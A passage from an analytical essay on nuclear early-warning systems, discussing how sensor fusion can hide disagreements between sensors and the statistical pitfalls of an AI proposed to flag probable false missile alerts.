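An officer who receives only the fused result cannot tell these situations apart. In the first, the satellite may have given a false alarm, or a weapon may be flying where the radar cannot detect it. The radar's figure of 1/1,000 would be wrong for such a weapon, because engineers based it on missiles that fly higher.

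The remedy is to keep each sensor's result next to the fused one and flag large disagreements. Richter and Tom suggest that separate algorithms for each type of sensor would indicate that China was preserving independent checks. Hays similarly wants American fusion software to preserve corroborating evidence from independent sensors. Officers also need access to the underlying data. Falcone and colleagues imagine a sergeant in 2028 who receives a missile warning but cannot inspect the raw readings because of the new software.

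Saltini and colleagues note that American alerts need two independent sensor systems to agree. A strong disagreement between them would therefore not trigger an alert, but it would be a good reason to give the event the "unclassified but tracked" status and direct a third sensor at it.

### An algorithm that argues for restraint

Sankaran (2019), in *A Different Use for Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Weapons Command and Control*, proposes using AI to tell leaders when an alert is probably false. Engineers would train the algorithm on past false alerts and warning failures. It would look for evidence against an attack when everyone else feared one, as Petrov did in 1983.

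The training data are a serious problem. There have been few grave false alarms and no real nuclear missile attacks, so the algorithm could learn to output "false" every time. Some of the examples are also hard to label. Sankaran cites General Leonard Perroots, who chose not to raise American readiness during a 1983 NATO exercise. Parts of the Soviet forces had moved to an unusual level of alert, so the evidence was real even though no attack followed.

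The algorithm would probably classify many new weapons as false alarms. For example, it could mistake a lone orbital weapon for a satellite launch, and Petrov's argument about numbers would reinforce the mistake.

Suppose the algorithm answers "false" for 95% of false alarms and 5% of attacks by known missiles. That answer is then 19 times as likely for a false alarm as for an attack by known missiles, which makes it useful evidence. If the algorithm also answers "false" for 95% of attacks by a new weapon, the answer is no evidence against such an attack.

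A better version would have to name a specific cause and test it. It could check whether the Moon was in the radar beam, whether sunlight was reflecting toward the satellite, or whether a government had announced a launch. If no known cause fitted, it would label the event "unexplained" rather than "false" or "attack". Leaders could use its output when deciding whether to launch missiles, where restraint matters most, but they should not cancel minor precautions, such as starting the bombers' engines, because of it.
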